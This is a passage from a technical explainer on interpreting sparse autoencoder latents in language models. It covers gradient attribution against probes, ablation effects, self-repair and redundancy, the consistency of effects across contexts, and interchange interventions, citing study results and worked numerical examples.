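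The edit-gradient covariance matters for ablation, where the size of the edit varies from prompt to prompt. Suppose a latent z is 0 on half the prompts and 2 on the other half, and the output is z²/4. The probe's slope is 0.5 and the average edit is −1, so the probe predicts a change of −0.5. The average attribution is −1, because the model is more sensitive where the edit is larger. Ablating the latent lowers the output by 0 on half the prompts and by 1 on the other half, so the actual average change is −0.5. In this example the probe happens to be right, and the attribution is twice the true size. The decomposition explains why the two estimates differ, but finding out which is closer to the true effect of an edit that size requires running the ablation.

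### How the two predictions compare in practice

Guo and colleagues tested both predictions on GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, each with one published dictionary at one layer of the residual stream. The eleven tasks included country capitals, birthplaces, occupations, antonyms, simple arithmetic and continuing a pattern from examples. They measured effects on the held-out prompts, using as the readout the log-probability of the correct answer divided by its standard deviation within the task.

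Most of the latents came from FDFI, a gradient-free method that ranks latents by their statistical importance for the output while allowing for correlations among them. The table gives the median size of the attribution relative to the probe's slope when steering these latents, then compares each prediction with the measured effects of ablating latents one at a time.

| Model | Attribution as a share of probe slope | Ablation sign correct, gradient | Ablation sign correct, probe | Correlation with ablation effect, gradient | Correlation with ablation effect, probe |
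|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4.6% | 92% | 21% | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.2% | 91% | 22% | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.8% | 93% | 17% | 0.57 | −0.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 97% | 35% | 0.97 | 0.42 |

Judged against the attribution, the probe therefore typically predicted effects more than twenty times too large. Noise in the fitted slopes could explain some of this gap but not all of it, because in simulations noise alone gave typical ratios of 6.7% to 22.6%. The Llama ratio rests on only 23 pairs of latent and task.

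The sign comparison leaves out ablations with no effect and counts a prediction of zero as wrong. The probe predicts zero whenever the latent is inactive at the final position, so much of its poor score comes from using only that position. Fitting probes to averages over all positions nearly eliminated these zero predictions, but the probes' predictions still had the opposite sign to the attribution for 16% to 54% of pairs. The correlations also show that, in the two Gemma models, the gradient predicted the direction of an effect better than its size.

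Attribution predicted the effects of very small steering edits almost perfectly. It had the right sign in all 380 cases, and the median ratio of measured effect to attribution was between 1.000 and 1.001. This mostly confirms that the gradient is correct, since the median edit changed the answer's probability by less than 0.1%. The test used the latents with the largest probe slopes, and these slopes were roughly 130 to 400 times the measured effects.

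The estimate becomes less accurate as the edit grows. When the researchers steered the FDFI-selected latents by an amount equal to each latent's maximum activation, the measured effect differed from the attribution by more than half the attribution's size for 4% to 24% of pairs, depending on the model. At five times the maximum, this happened for 65% to 74% of pairs. These figures probably understate the attribution's error, because each measurement averages steering in both directions, which cancels part of the error from curvature.

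Rankings also got worse as the steps grew. Attribution ranked the latent with the strongest steering response first in all 28 combinations of model and task at the smallest step in this comparison, in 16 at one maximum activation, and in 5 at five times the maximum. Random choice would get about 3 right. Attribution is therefore a poor guide to which latent will produce the strongest response under the very large clamps that some steering experiments use.

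Guo and colleagues also used each method to choose up to ten latents per task and ablated them together on held-out prompts. Latents chosen using gradients, which the GradSAE method also uses, had larger effects than those chosen using correlations, rank tests or probe slopes in all 28 combinations. They had larger effects than those chosen using FDFI in 23 of the 28, but this advantage was not statistically clear, and on Gemma-2-2B the average favoured FDFI. The test measured the change in the answer's log-probability, which the gradient-based choice had maximised on other prompts, and a larger change does not necessarily make a better intervention.

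### The "Turkish" example

For the earlier prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", ablating the latent that FDFI ranked first changed the standardised log-probability of "Turkish" by 0.015, compared with a gradient prediction of 0.012. Ablating the latent ranked 23rd changed it by 0.201, compared with a prediction of 0.224. Per unit of edit, the predicted effect was about 75 times as strong for the lower-ranked latent. The gradient also predicted that both ablations would make the correct answer more likely, which the activation ranking alone could not show.

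The researchers chose this example using a rule they wrote after seeing the overall results. The rule required the gradient-selected group of latents to have a larger effect than the FDFI group, and only one combination of model and task qualified.

On another prompt from the same task, "Italy's most widely spoken language is", the predictions were again close to the measured effects for the two individual latents, but they had the wrong sign for groups of ten. The summed predictions were +0.176 for ablating the FDFI group and +0.316 for ablating the gradient-selected group, while the measured effects were −0.142 and −0.066. The group edits were five to six times as large as the edit to the lower-ranked latent, and the latents in a group can also interact.

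### What a high or low attribution leaves open

Even a perfect estimate of each latent's effect would not give the effect of removing several together, because the separate effects need not add up. For example, if an output equals z₁ + z₂ but is capped at 1, and both latents are at 1, ablating either one alone leaves the output at 1. Both attributions are therefore correctly zero, but ablating both latents reduces the output to 0.

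For the same reason, attribution cannot show that a latent is necessary for a behaviour or is the only mechanism behind it. A high attribution value means the output is sensitive to the latent near the model's normal operating point. Other latents or the error term may carry the same information and be able to support the behaviour without that latent. Guo and colleagues likewise treat necessity, sufficiency and sole responsibility as broader questions than the one attribution answers.

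Attribution is best used to decide which latents to ablate. The highest-ranked latents need real ablations, on prompts not used for the ranking and at the size of edit the claim is about. A random sample of low-ranked latents is also worth ablating, because a saturated component can have a large effect but a small gradient, so a gradient-based shortlist would miss it. A modest number of exact runs may correct much of the error in the gradient estimates. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that four components accounted for 80% of the error on test prompts in GPT-2, and that a component's error on calibration prompts predicted its error on the test prompts well.

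## What a small ablation effect means

Suppose a latent labelled "French" is active throughout a French prompt, but ablating it lowers the logit of the correct French word by only 0.01. The simplest explanation is that the model does not use the latent. Other possible explanations are that other latents or the error term carry the same information, that later layers make up for the loss, that the experiment measured the wrong position or output, or that the output was too saturated to change much. These explanations predict different results in follow-up experiments.

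| Explanation | Follow-up experiment | Result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong position or readout | Ablate at every position and measure the whole output distribution | A clear effect appears |
| Saturated output | Measure logits, then make the edit gradually larger | The logits move, or an effect appears only beyond a certain size of edit |
| Other latents or the error term carry the information | Remove them together with the latent | The joint effect is much larger than the sum of the separate effects |
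| Later layers compensate | Hold the later blocks at their original outputs | The effect grows |
| The model does not use the latent | All of the above | The latent never has more effect than matched controls |

### Position, readout and saturation

Mistakes in the set-up are the easiest explanation to check. Guo and colleagues' data showed that ablating only at the final position can miss a latent that is active earlier in the prompt. Measuring only the target logit can also miss an effect that a broader readout, such as KL divergence, can reveal.

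It also helps to measure the ablation's effect inside the model. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024) ablates a latent in one layer and records how much each latent in the next layer's dictionary changes, while keeping the error term fixed. If those latents change but the output does not, later computation does depend on the ablated latent, and the next step is to find where the difference disappears.

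Saturation inside the network is harder to detect than saturation of the final probability, which is easy to spot because the logit still moves. Suppose a later component adds up its inputs but cannot output more than 1, and three latents each contribute 1. Ablating one latent reduces the sum from 3 to 2 and leaves the output at 1. To test for this, we can subtract increasing multiples of the latent's contribution. Subtracting twice the contribution reduces the sum to 1 and still leaves the output unchanged, but subtracting 2.5 times the contribution reduces the sum to 0.5, and the output falls.

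That result would be evidence that later layers respond to the latent's decoder direction. As with the negative clamps discussed earlier, it would not be evidence that the latent is necessary for the behaviour. Large edits along almost any direction can also damage a model, so the matched controls need to use edits of the same size.

### When other latents carry the same information

The three latents in this example are also redundant, since any one of them is enough to keep the output at 1. Dictionaries can easily produce such redundancy. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes how training can split a broad concept into many narrow latents. In a related problem called absorption, a general latent stops firing on inputs where a more specific one fires instead. For example, a latent for numbers may not fire on dates because dates have their own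 latent. Ablating the number latent on a date then has no effect, even if the model depends heavily on the date being a number.

Joint ablation removes several latents at once. In the example, ablating all three reduces the output to 0, although ablating each one separately had no effect. Ablating only two would still leave the output at 1, so a joint ablation can also show no effect if it misses one copy of the information. The missed copy may be in the error term. If so, the latent should have a much larger effect when both runs use the reconstruction without the error term.

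Hoang and colleagues ablated groups of selected latents at the final position of the prompt, across 12 combinations of task and autoencoder design. Accuracy fell in all 12, by 4.3 to 82.1 percentage points. The drop was always larger than the average drop from ablating random groups of the same size with similar activation frequency and strength. This comparison is needed because ablating more latents usually lowers accuracy more, whichever latents they are. The researchers note that the result does not show that each latent in a group is necessary.

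The harder problem is finding the right group, because 100 active latents form 4,950 pairs and far more groups of three or four. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) propose a search that takes less compute. They first remove a known set of components, then measure how much more each remaining component matters than it did before.

One test of this used attention heads in GPT-2 Small. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", three heads help write "Mary" to the output. Ablating all three changed the logit difference between the two names, initially 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensated. Ablating the backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

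Ranking heads by how much their effect grew separated the eight backups from other heads with a score of 0.941, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The best attribution method that used only the intact model scored 0.665. When the researchers instead removed other groups of three heads with similar overall effects, the score fell to about 0.40. The backups therefore responded to the loss of the original three heads rather than to damage in general.

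Gong and colleagues also proved that a completely dormant backup can have exactly the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect as a component that does nothing. Ablating one latent in an otherwise normal run can therefore show that the model does not need it there, but not that the latent would be irrelevant if something else failed. They worked with heads, but the procedure should carry over to latents. A researcher would ablate the latents that seem to contribute most to the behavior, then retest the one that had no effect.

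### When later layers compensate

Later parts of a model can offset the effect of an ablation, which researchers call self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* found that ablating one attention layer can cause another to compensate, and that late MLP layers tend to lower the score of the most likely token. These effects occurred even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and might be expected to encourage backups.

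*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) studied individual attention heads on ordinary text. It defines self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit when a head is ablated, minus the change in the head's direct effect on that logit. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. By this definition, the later neuron in the earlier worked example produced self-repair of 1.7 when it switched off.

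Researchers replaced each attention head's output with its output on unrelated text and found self-repair in many later-layer heads, across several families of models. The self-repair was incomplete on average, but it varied greatly from token to token. It sometimes exceeded the head's original effect, so the ablation made the correct token more likely.

Part of the effect comes from layer normalisation, which divides the residual stream by its overall size before the model computes logits. Removing a component usually makes the stream smaller, so normalisation scales up everything that remains. For example, suppose the correct logit is 15, the ablated component contributes 0.5, and normalisation scales up what remains by 2%. The new logit is (15 − 0.5) × 1.02 = 14.79, so it falls by only 0.21 instead of 0.5. On average, normalisation offset about 30% of a head's direct effect, though Rushing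 and Nanda treat this figure as a rough indication.

The same arithmetic applies when we subtract a latent's contribution. We can avoid the problem by fixing the normalisation scale at its original value during the ablation. Using a logit difference also helps, because the rescaling then acts on the difference rather than on the whole logit. If the correct token's logit is 2 higher than a competing token's, a 2% rescaling adds only 0.04 to the difference.

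Rushing and Nanda also found neurons in the last MLP layer that had been partly cancelling a head's contribution and cancelled less after the ablation. A few neurons accounted for much of the repair on any one prompt, but they differed between prompts. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue instead, in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, that the compensating components are counterweights that already oppose the signal in a normal run, so removing the signal also removes the opposition. To test this, they took four models that judged statements true or false. In each, they gradually moved the activations of one or two important neurons from their normal values towards their values on the opposite kind of statement. A backup that switches on after damage should do nothing until the signal falls far enough, whereas a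 counterweight should respond in proportion to the change from the start.

The responses were close to linear in the strength of the edit. Of 81 later directions that these neurons could affect, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those opposed the neurons. Lines fitted at three edit strengths also predicted the responses at intermediate strengths fairly well. The evidence comes mainly from one task, and the researchers chose directions that promote or suppress words such as "true" and "false", so it does not rule out backups elsewhere.

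If another component always offsets the latent's effect, a small total effect from ablation correctly measures how much the output depends on the latent in normal use, and the direct effect is an overestimate. If a backup component becomes active only after the ablation, the total effect understates what the latent was doing before. Reducing the latent's activation by a quarter, a half and three quarters can help distinguish the two cases, since a backup with a threshold would produce a bend in the plot of total effect against the size of the reduction.

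Some cancellation happens without any ablation. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to write a vector that partly opposes what the previous layer wrote. Doubling one layer's contribution made the next layer oppose it more strongly. The paper suggests, but did not directly test, that layers write several candidate interpretations and the next layer removes the wrong ones. If so, a latent could have an accurate label and still have almost no effect on the output, because the next layer routinely removes what it represents.

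The best test for compensation is path patching with every later block frozen at its normal output. If the ablation's effect becomes much larger, the later blocks were offsetting it. A small effect is less informative, because the latent may work entirely through the frozen blocks. The researcher then needs to record what the ablation changes at intermediate layers, or repeat the ablation after removing likely backups.

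These studies ablated heads, layers and neurons, so we cannot infer from them how much self-repair to expect for a typical latent. Rushing and Nanda argue that partial repair rarely prevents researchers from finding the most important components, because those have far larger effects than the rest. Researchers are more likely to wrongly dismiss latents with borderline effects.

### Ablating latents for single words

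Cho and colleagues ablated latents, and their results show how hard it can be to separate these explanations. They chose latents that respond to one word and its variants because the expected effect is clear. Ablating a latent for "triangle", for example, should make "triangle" less likely. Their dataset covered 3.9 million latents in six models and three families of autoencoders: Gemma Scope (grouped with a dictionary for GPT-2 Small), Llama Scope, and BatchTopK, a set of community-trained dictionaries.

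For the ablations, they selected latents whose decoder direction matched one word's embedding much more closely than any other. They compared each with other latents from the same dictionary whose average activation was within a factor of two, and measured three things:

- Necessity is whether ablation lowers the word's final logit more than ablating the controls does.
- Anchoring is whether ablation changes the logit lens's score for the word at a later layer more than ablating the controls does.
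- Recovery is the share of latents whose word keeps roughly its original rank under the logit lens at the same layer. The rank can be up to twice what it was, with a floor of 5, so a fall from first to third still counts as recovery.

The table shows the seven combinations in which they tested every available layer. For GPT-2 Small they tested only one layer.

| Model | Dictionaries | Layers showing necessity | Median logit change | Layers anchoring at least one later layer | Recovery |
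|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Gemma Scope | 26 of 26 | −0.0024 | 25 of 26 | 70.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | −0.0050 | 25 of 25 | 68.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Gemma Scope | 42 of 42 | −0.0055 | 41 of 42 | 62.1% |
| Gemma-3-1B | Gemma Scope | 9 of 26 | −0.0030 | 24 of 26 | 90.8% |
| Gemma-3-1B | BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | −0.0270 | 24 of 25 | 68.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama Scope | 31 of 32 | −0.3744 | 10 of 32 | 97.7% |
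| DeepSeek-R1-8B | Llama Scope | 28 of 32 | −0.0031 | 11 of 32 | 95.5% |

Ablation lowered the word's logit significantly more than the controls did in 178 of 208 layers, after correcting for multiple tests. This is good evidence that the latents as a group affect the output. But the typical effect was tiny. A logit change of −0.0024 lowers a word's odds by about 0.2%, and Llama-3.1-8B was the only model in which the median latent had a substantial effect. The averages were larger than the medians, so a minority of latents accounted for much of the effect. Some of the small values may also reflect the choice of target token, as noted earlier.

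The earlier contrast between late ablations, which change the output directly, and early ones, which disturb later layers, comes from the Gemma models. Across Gemma-2-2B's layers, the correlation between depth and the size of the logit change was 0.70 with Gemma Scope and 0.97 with BatchTopK. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average logit change was instead largest at layer 1, at −1.83, and had shrunk to −0.11 by layer 30.

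"Recovery" is a misleading name because it is measured at the same layer as the ablation, before any later layer has run, so high recovery cannot be evidence of self-repair. Cho and colleagues interpret it as local redundancy, meaning that the rest of the activation still supports the word. But a latent that does nothing would also score highly, and their control latents recovered at least 99.96% of the time. Recovery is therefore informative only alongside evidence that the ablation had an effect. There is such evidence for Llama-3.1-8B, where the median logit fell by 0.37. The DeepSeek result is harder to interpret because the median latent barely changed the logit.

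The contrast between 96–98% recovery with Llama Scope and 62–71% with Gemma Scope on the Gemma 2 models is also seriously confounded. The researchers tested Llama Scope only on the Llama and DeepSeek models, and the other dictionaries only on other models, so the difference could come from the models rather than the autoencoders. They acknowledge that the autoencoder families also differ in training data, dictionary size, training method and whether the dictionary was converted to another format after training. The high recovery with Gemma Scope on Gemma-3-1B is another reason not to attribute the contrast to the autoencoder family alone.

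Comparisons within the same model are more informative. For 627 pairs of latents matched by word and layer, ablating BatchTopK latents disturbed later layers more than ablating Gemma Scope latents did, but recovery was almost the same, at 67.5% and 65.6%. A separate test on 142 matched words compared two activation functions, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the largest latents, and JumpReLU, which keeps those above a threshold. The layer and dictionary size were the same for both. Ablation did more damage with JumpReLU, the opposite of what one would expect if BatchTopK's activation function explained its stronger effects.

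Selecting latents by their decoder directions creates another problem, because any vector that points towards a word's embedding might affect that word's logit, regardless of its source. To check this, the researchers compared the single-word latents with the most similarly aligned latents they could find. The single-word latents had a significantly larger effect in eight of nine tests. However, at layer 1 of Llama-3.1-8B, the comparison latents lowered the logit by 1.32 on average, compared with 1.91 for the single-word latents, so alignment with the word may explain a substantial part of the effect there.

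### What "the model uses this latent" can mean

The effect of ablating a latent depends on the dictionary as well as the model. At layer 1 of Gemma-2-2B, Cho and colleagues compared TopK dictionaries of the same size that kept different numbers of latents active. The average logit change from ablating a single-word latent shrank from −0.152 with 25 active latents to −0.094 with 50, −0.060 with 75 and −0.036 with 100. One plausible reason is that each latent contributed less to the reconstruction when more were active. JumpReLU dictionaries with different numbers of active latents showed no such trend.

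The dictionary also affects what counts as one latent. At layer 22, ablating the Gemma Scope latent for "al" lowered that token's logit by 0.38, while ablating its BatchTopK counterpart lowered it by 2.72. One was labeled "the word et" and the other "et al. citation abbreviation", so the two dictionaries may have divided the same information differently. In the earlier example with a capped output, the original dictionary gives three null results, but a dictionary that merged the three latents into one would give an ablation effect of −1 on the same model.

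Ablating a latent tests whether the output depends on one vector, the latent's activation times its decoder direction. The dictionary determines that vector, so the claim that the model uses the latent is incomplete unless it specifies the dictionary, the input and the readout. If the ablation has no effect, the model can produce the same output without that vector, but it may still rely on the concept described by the latent's label.

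*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) found that dictionaries trained by the same method from different random starting points only partly overlap, and that the overlap shrinks as the number of latents grows. Agreement between dictionaries can also depend on the type of latent. Cho and colleagues compared two dictionary families on Gemma-2-2B and counted the later layers that each latent anchored. The counts differed by at most two for 93% of pairs tied to code or mathematics, but for only 29% of pairs tied to function words.

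*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) directly tests whether a causal claim carries over to another dictionary. In a vision model, it ablates a latent in one dictionary, ablates its closest match in another, and compares the changes in the output. Because one latent may correspond to several in the second dictionary, it also tries combinations of up to eight latents and a weighted sum of the whole dictionary. If ablating single matched latents has different effects but ablating matched groups has the same effect, this is evidence that the model depends on the information the groups share and that the dictionaries divide it up differently.

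## Checking whether a latent's effect is the same in different contexts

An average ablation effect can hide opposite effects on different prompts, so testing whether a latent's effect is uniform requires comparing the results context by context.

### How one direction can have many effects

Ablating latent j always subtracts a multiple of the same decoder direction d_j. If the logits were a fixed linear function of the activation, every ablation would change them in the same proportions, and only the size of the change would vary. But the attention, MLPs and normalisation between the latent and the logits can each change those proportions from one context to another.

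Attention can make a latent's effect depend on the other words in the prompt. Suppose a latent makes an attention head attend to an earlier word, and the head copies that word to the output. Ablating the latent then lowers the logit of "apple" if the earlier word is "apple", and the logit of "car" if it is "car". *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) used model weights to find latents whose decoder directions were predicted to strongly affect where the next layer's heads attend, then ablated each one on the prompt where it was most active. For latents predicted to narrow what a position looks for, the median change in attention was 43 to 2,161 times as large as for a comparison latent active at the same position, depending on the test.

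An ablation can change an MLP neuron's activation in one context and not in another, because the neuron may already be off. In the earlier worked example, ablating latent 1 switched off a neuron that had been lowering the logit. In a context where that neuron was already off, the same ablation would have lowered the logit by 6.0 instead of 4.3. If the neuron also wrote to other tokens' logits, the relative sizes of the ablation's effects on different logits would change as well.

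Even after the last layer, normalisation can make the same latent contribution have different effects in different contexts. Suppose the final vector has two coordinates, and the model divides it by its length to get the logits of two tokens. A latent contributes (3, 0), and everything else contributes (0, 4). The logits are (0.6, 0.8) with the latent and (0, 1) without it, so ablation changes them by (−0.6, +0.2). If everything else contributes (0, −4) instead, the change is (−0.6, −0.2). Ablating the latent therefore raises the second token's logit in the first context and lowers it in the second.

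### Counting the tokens that an ablation affects

Early dictionary studies often described effects one latent at a time. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) found that removing a latent for apostrophes mainly lowered the logit of a following "s". *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* turned such observations into a measure of how few tokens an ablation affects.

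The measure uses the median-corrected logit changes described earlier. The researchers joined the changes at T positions, from the ablated one onwards, into one vector Δ. With a vocabulary of V tokens, the score is

(‖Δ‖₁ / ‖Δ‖₂)² / (V · T)

where ‖Δ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute changes and ‖Δ‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. The part before the division by V · T is an effective number of affected tokens. For the changes (4, 0, 0, 0) it is (4/4)² = 1, which gives a score of 25%, and for (1, −1, 1, −1) it is (4/2)² = 4, which gives 100%.

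The scores of 10–14% mentioned earlier came from layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with T = 16. They amount to roughly 5,000 to 7,000 tokens per position, so the effects were sparse only by comparison. Random vectors would score about 64%, close to the 60% for a single residual stream coordinate. Dictionaries with more active latents had sparser effects, but the trend reversed at 512 active latents, a number approaching the activation's 768 coordinates.

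This measure cannot show whether a latent's effect is the same across contexts, because it scores each ablation separately and does not depend on which tokens changed. A latent that lowers only "apple" in one context and only "car" in another gets the same excellent score in both.

### Measuring agreement between contexts

Hoang and colleagues compare the affected tokens directly, in a method they call Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis (FEGA). They ablate one latent in up to 64 contexts where it is active and record the change in all the logits at the position where the model answers. The result is a cloud of vectors Δ₁, …, Δₙ, one per context. Dividing each by its length gives a direction v_i = Δ_i / ‖Δ_i‖, and the one-direction score is the average cosine similarity between pairs of different contexts:

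C = (1 / (n(n − 1))) Σ_{i≠k} v_i · v_k

A score of 1 means every ablation changed the logits in the same proportions. Effects in unrelated directions give a score near 0, and opposite effects lower it further.

For example, removing a latent might change the logits of two tokens by (−2, 0), (−4, −3) and (0, −1) in three contexts. The directions of these changes are (−1, 0), (−0.8, −0.6) and (0, −1). Their pairwise cosines are 0.8, 0 and 0.6, and C is the average, 0.47. If the third change were (−12, −5), the cosines would be 0.80, 0.92 and 0.97, and C would be 0.90. If it were (3, 0), removing the latent would raise the first logit in that context instead of lowering it as in the other two, and C would be −0.33.

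FEGA labels a latent as having one direction only if it scores at least 0.80. It also needs at least eight usable contexts, so the three-context example would not qualify. If a latent fails, FEGA tests it for other patterns in a fixed order: two opposite directions on one line, several separate directions, a subspace of at most eight dimensions, and an average direction with a few systematic kinds of variation around it.

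Because the score uses only directions, a latent can pass even if its effect is strong in one context and negligible in the rest. Hoang and colleagues add a warning when the standard deviation of the effect sizes exceeds their mean.

### Latents that matter without a fixed effect

The method was applied to Gemma-2-2B using three autoencoders trained on the residual stream after layer 12, each with about 65,000 latents. One used ReLU and another used TopK. The third, Matryoshka Batch TopK, combines nested dictionaries of increasing size with a limit on how many latents can be active across a batch of tokens.

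Four tasks required the model to use information from the prompt:

- Literal Sequence Copying repeats a string of random words, and the model has to supply the word that followed it the first time.
- Word Content assigns labels to groups of random words, and the model has to give the label of the group that appears among distractors.
- PrOntoQA supplies rules about invented categories, such as "every storpist is a stopin", for the model to complete.
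- Token Translation gives a few translated words and asks for another, so it also draws on vocabulary that the model learned in training.

For each task, the researchers selected latents that were active at the final position on at least 90% of the examples and were similarly reliable across at least 90% of the prompt families (groups of prompts with the same examples or rules). This gave 4 to 78 latents per task and autoencoder. They then ablated these latents jointly, as described earlier, keeping the error term. The table shows the accuracy left on each task, from an initial 100%, followed by the average for 20 matched random sets.

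| Task | ReLU: selected / control | TopK: selected / control | Matryoshka: selected / control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal Sequence Copying | 95.7% / 98.3% | 65.1% / 95.7% | 64.3% / 95.8% |
| Word Content | 76.5% / 93.4% | 18.4% / 93.6% | 19.9% / 94.7% |
| PrOntoQA | 71.3% / 94.4% | 47.1% / 95.7% | 17.9% / 92.1% |
| Token Translation | 89.9% / 98.7% | 72.9% / 98.2% | 66.0% / 97.5% |

Ablating only nine latents produced the TopK result for Word Content. This is strong evidence that the model's performance depends on the set, especially since the researchers chose the latents based on when they were active rather than on their effects.

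For comparison, they took latents involved in recalling which country a city is in. These came from RAVEL, a task that tests whether swapping latents between prompts changes one fact about a city without changing others. They then ablated the latents one at a time and measured the effect of each, this time using the reconstruction in both runs.

| Outcome | In-context tasks, all autoencoders | Factual, ReLU | Factual, TopK | Factual, Matryoshka |
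|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | 239 | 12,900 | 2,828 | 3,654 |
| Insufficient evidence | 0 | 5,185 | 1,661 | 1,904 |
| Eligible for testing | 239 | 7,715 | 1,167 | 1,750 |
| One direction | 3 | 5 | 14 | 6 |
| Another simple pattern | 3 | 1,090 | 435 | 533 |
| Diffuse | 74 | 1,860 | 277 | 452 |
| Undefined | 159 | 4,760 | 441 | 759 |

Only 3 of the 239 in-context latents had one stable direction. The total includes some latents more than once, because the same latent can qualify for several tasks. For example, four of the five latents in the TopK set for Literal Sequence Copying are also among the nine in the set for Word Content.

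Hoang and colleagues conclude that factual latents have more structured effects than in-context ones. This holds for the other simple patterns, which account for 14% to 37% of eligible factual latents but about 1% of the in-context ones. Single directions, however, were no more common among factual latents (0.06% to 1.2%) than among in-context ones (1.3%). Even a latent tied to a stable fact rarely had one fixed effect on the logits. They suggest that removing a latent for France might favour "Japan" in one prompt and "Spanish" in another, depending on the wording.

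The in-context latents are likely to have varied effects because of how the researchers chose them. A latent that helps to copy many different words has to raise a different logit each time. Its effect on the logit of the correct answer could still be the same in every context, but FEGA would not detect this because it compares changes to fixed tokens. A latent with a varied cloud can therefore still have one consistent function.

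### Undefined results and the choice of thresholds

The "insufficient evidence" group contains 40% to 59% of the selected factual latents. Most are in this group because ablation had a measurable effect in fewer than eight contexts, although FEGA can also reject a latent if more than 30% of its ablations did almost nothing. The experiment does not show whether these latents have one direction or many.

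"Undefined" latents had enough contexts, but their effects matched none of the patterns. They also did not qualify as "diffuse", which requires evidence that the effects spread over many dimensions. A latent's effects can vary too much to fit a small subspace but too little to count as diffuse. The undefined group contains two thirds of the in-context latents and 38% to 62% of the eligible factual ones, so the experiment gives little basis for estimating how common diffuse effects are.

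The undefined group does not weaken the finding that single directions are rare, because every latent in it had already failed the one-direction test. Changing the threshold of 0.80 could change the finding, however. Hoang and colleagues describe their thresholds as reporting rules, not universal constants. With many contexts, a score of C means the effects have an average cosine of about √C with their mean direction. A latent at the threshold has an average cosine of about 0.89, while one that scores 0.50 still has an average of about 0.71. The second latent has a substantial shared effect, but FEGA counts it as a failure along with latents that score zero, so the counts alone don't show how many latents narrowly missed the threshold.

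The score also weights changes in all logits equally, whether or not the token is relevant. Suppose ablating a latent lowers the "France" logit by 1 in every context and also moves the logits of 10,000 unrelated tokens by 0.02, up or down at random in each context. The squared length of each effect is 1 + 10,000 × 0.02² = 5, of which only 1 comes from "France". The cosine between two contexts is therefore about 0.2, and the latent fails badly even though its effect on "France" never changes. Shifting every logit equally would also raise the score without changing any probability, because FEGA does not subtract the median change.

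The results also come from one layer of one model, and from latents chosen for particular tasks. Layer 12 is near the middle of Gemma-2-2B, so many later blocks can alter the effect. Latents in the last layers may be more consistent because fewer blocks follow them. Hoang and colleagues propose repeating the analysis at successive layers to find where an effect spreads out.

### Naming a latent by its effect

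Some researchers label latents by the tokens they promote as well as by the text that activates them. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, tested two ways to do this. VocabProj applies the logit lens to the decoder direction. TokenChange clamps the latent to a high value on 32 random passages and averages the change in each token's logit over all positions and passages. A language model then describes the most affected tokens. Labels from both methods usually predicted the text generated under steering better than labels based on activating passages did.

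Neither VocabProj nor TokenChange shows how much a latent's effect varies between contexts. VocabProj gives one list of tokens regardless of context. TokenChange averages over contexts, so if a latent raises a token's logit by 2 in half of them and lowers it by 2 in the other half, the average change is zero. If the latent raises a different token in each context, the average may contain only small changes, and the label will describe whichever tokens happened to rank highest. *From Input to Output* (2026) reports that in middle layers, neither the activating text nor the vocabulary projection reliably describes a latent's causal effect.

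A single successful ablation is also not enough to support such a name. Liu and Deng selected latents whose decoder directions pointed towards a coherent group of tokens, then ablated each one on its most activating prompt. The logit of the top token changed by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the model and layer, versus 0.02 to 0.13 for comparison latents. This is good evidence that the latent affects the token identified from its decoder direction on that prompt, but the effect may be different or much weaker on other prompts.

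A name such as "promotes *France*" is a claim about one logit, so the simplest check is to ablate the latent in a few dozen new contexts and report how often the *France* logit falls and by how much. The one-direction score is more useful for a claim about the latent's whole effect on the output. Computing the same score for matched controls helps, since normalisation and general damage could make the effects of unrelated edits somewhat similar.

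The contexts tested should cover every kind of text to which a latent's name will apply. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) describes a latent for refusing requests that was identified in chat-formatted text but failed to generalise to ordinary web text. If a latent's effect is consistent only in chat, its name should include that condition.

The name of a latent that supports copying or rule-following can refer to a role in the prompt instead of a fixed token. For example, the name "raises the logit of the word that followed this phrase earlier" could be accurate in every context, even though the word changes. To test that name, a researcher would compare the logit of the word that fills the role in each prompt with the logits of other words from the same prompt.

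## Swapping latents between inputs to test what they carry

Ablating a latent can show that the output depends on it, but not what information it carries. Suppose ablating a latent on the word "Paris" makes the model less likely to answer that Paris is in France. The latent might carry the country, the language, or just the fact that Paris is a city. An interchange intervention, which is a form of patching, can help distinguish these possibilities. Researchers replace the latent's value with its value on another city, such as Tokyo, and check which of the model's answers change to match Tokyo.

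### Moving Paris to Japan

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, turned this idea into a benchmark. To test whether a set S of latents carries a city's country, a researcher would:

1. Run the model on a source prompt, such as "Tokyo is a large city", and store the activations of the latents in S at the token "Tokyo".
2. Run it on a base prompt, such as "Paris is in the country of", and replace the activations of those latents at "Paris" with the stored ones.
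3. Check whether the answer is now "Japan".
4. Make the same replacement on prompts about other attributes. "People in Paris speak" should still give "French", and "Paris is in the continent of" should still give "Europe".

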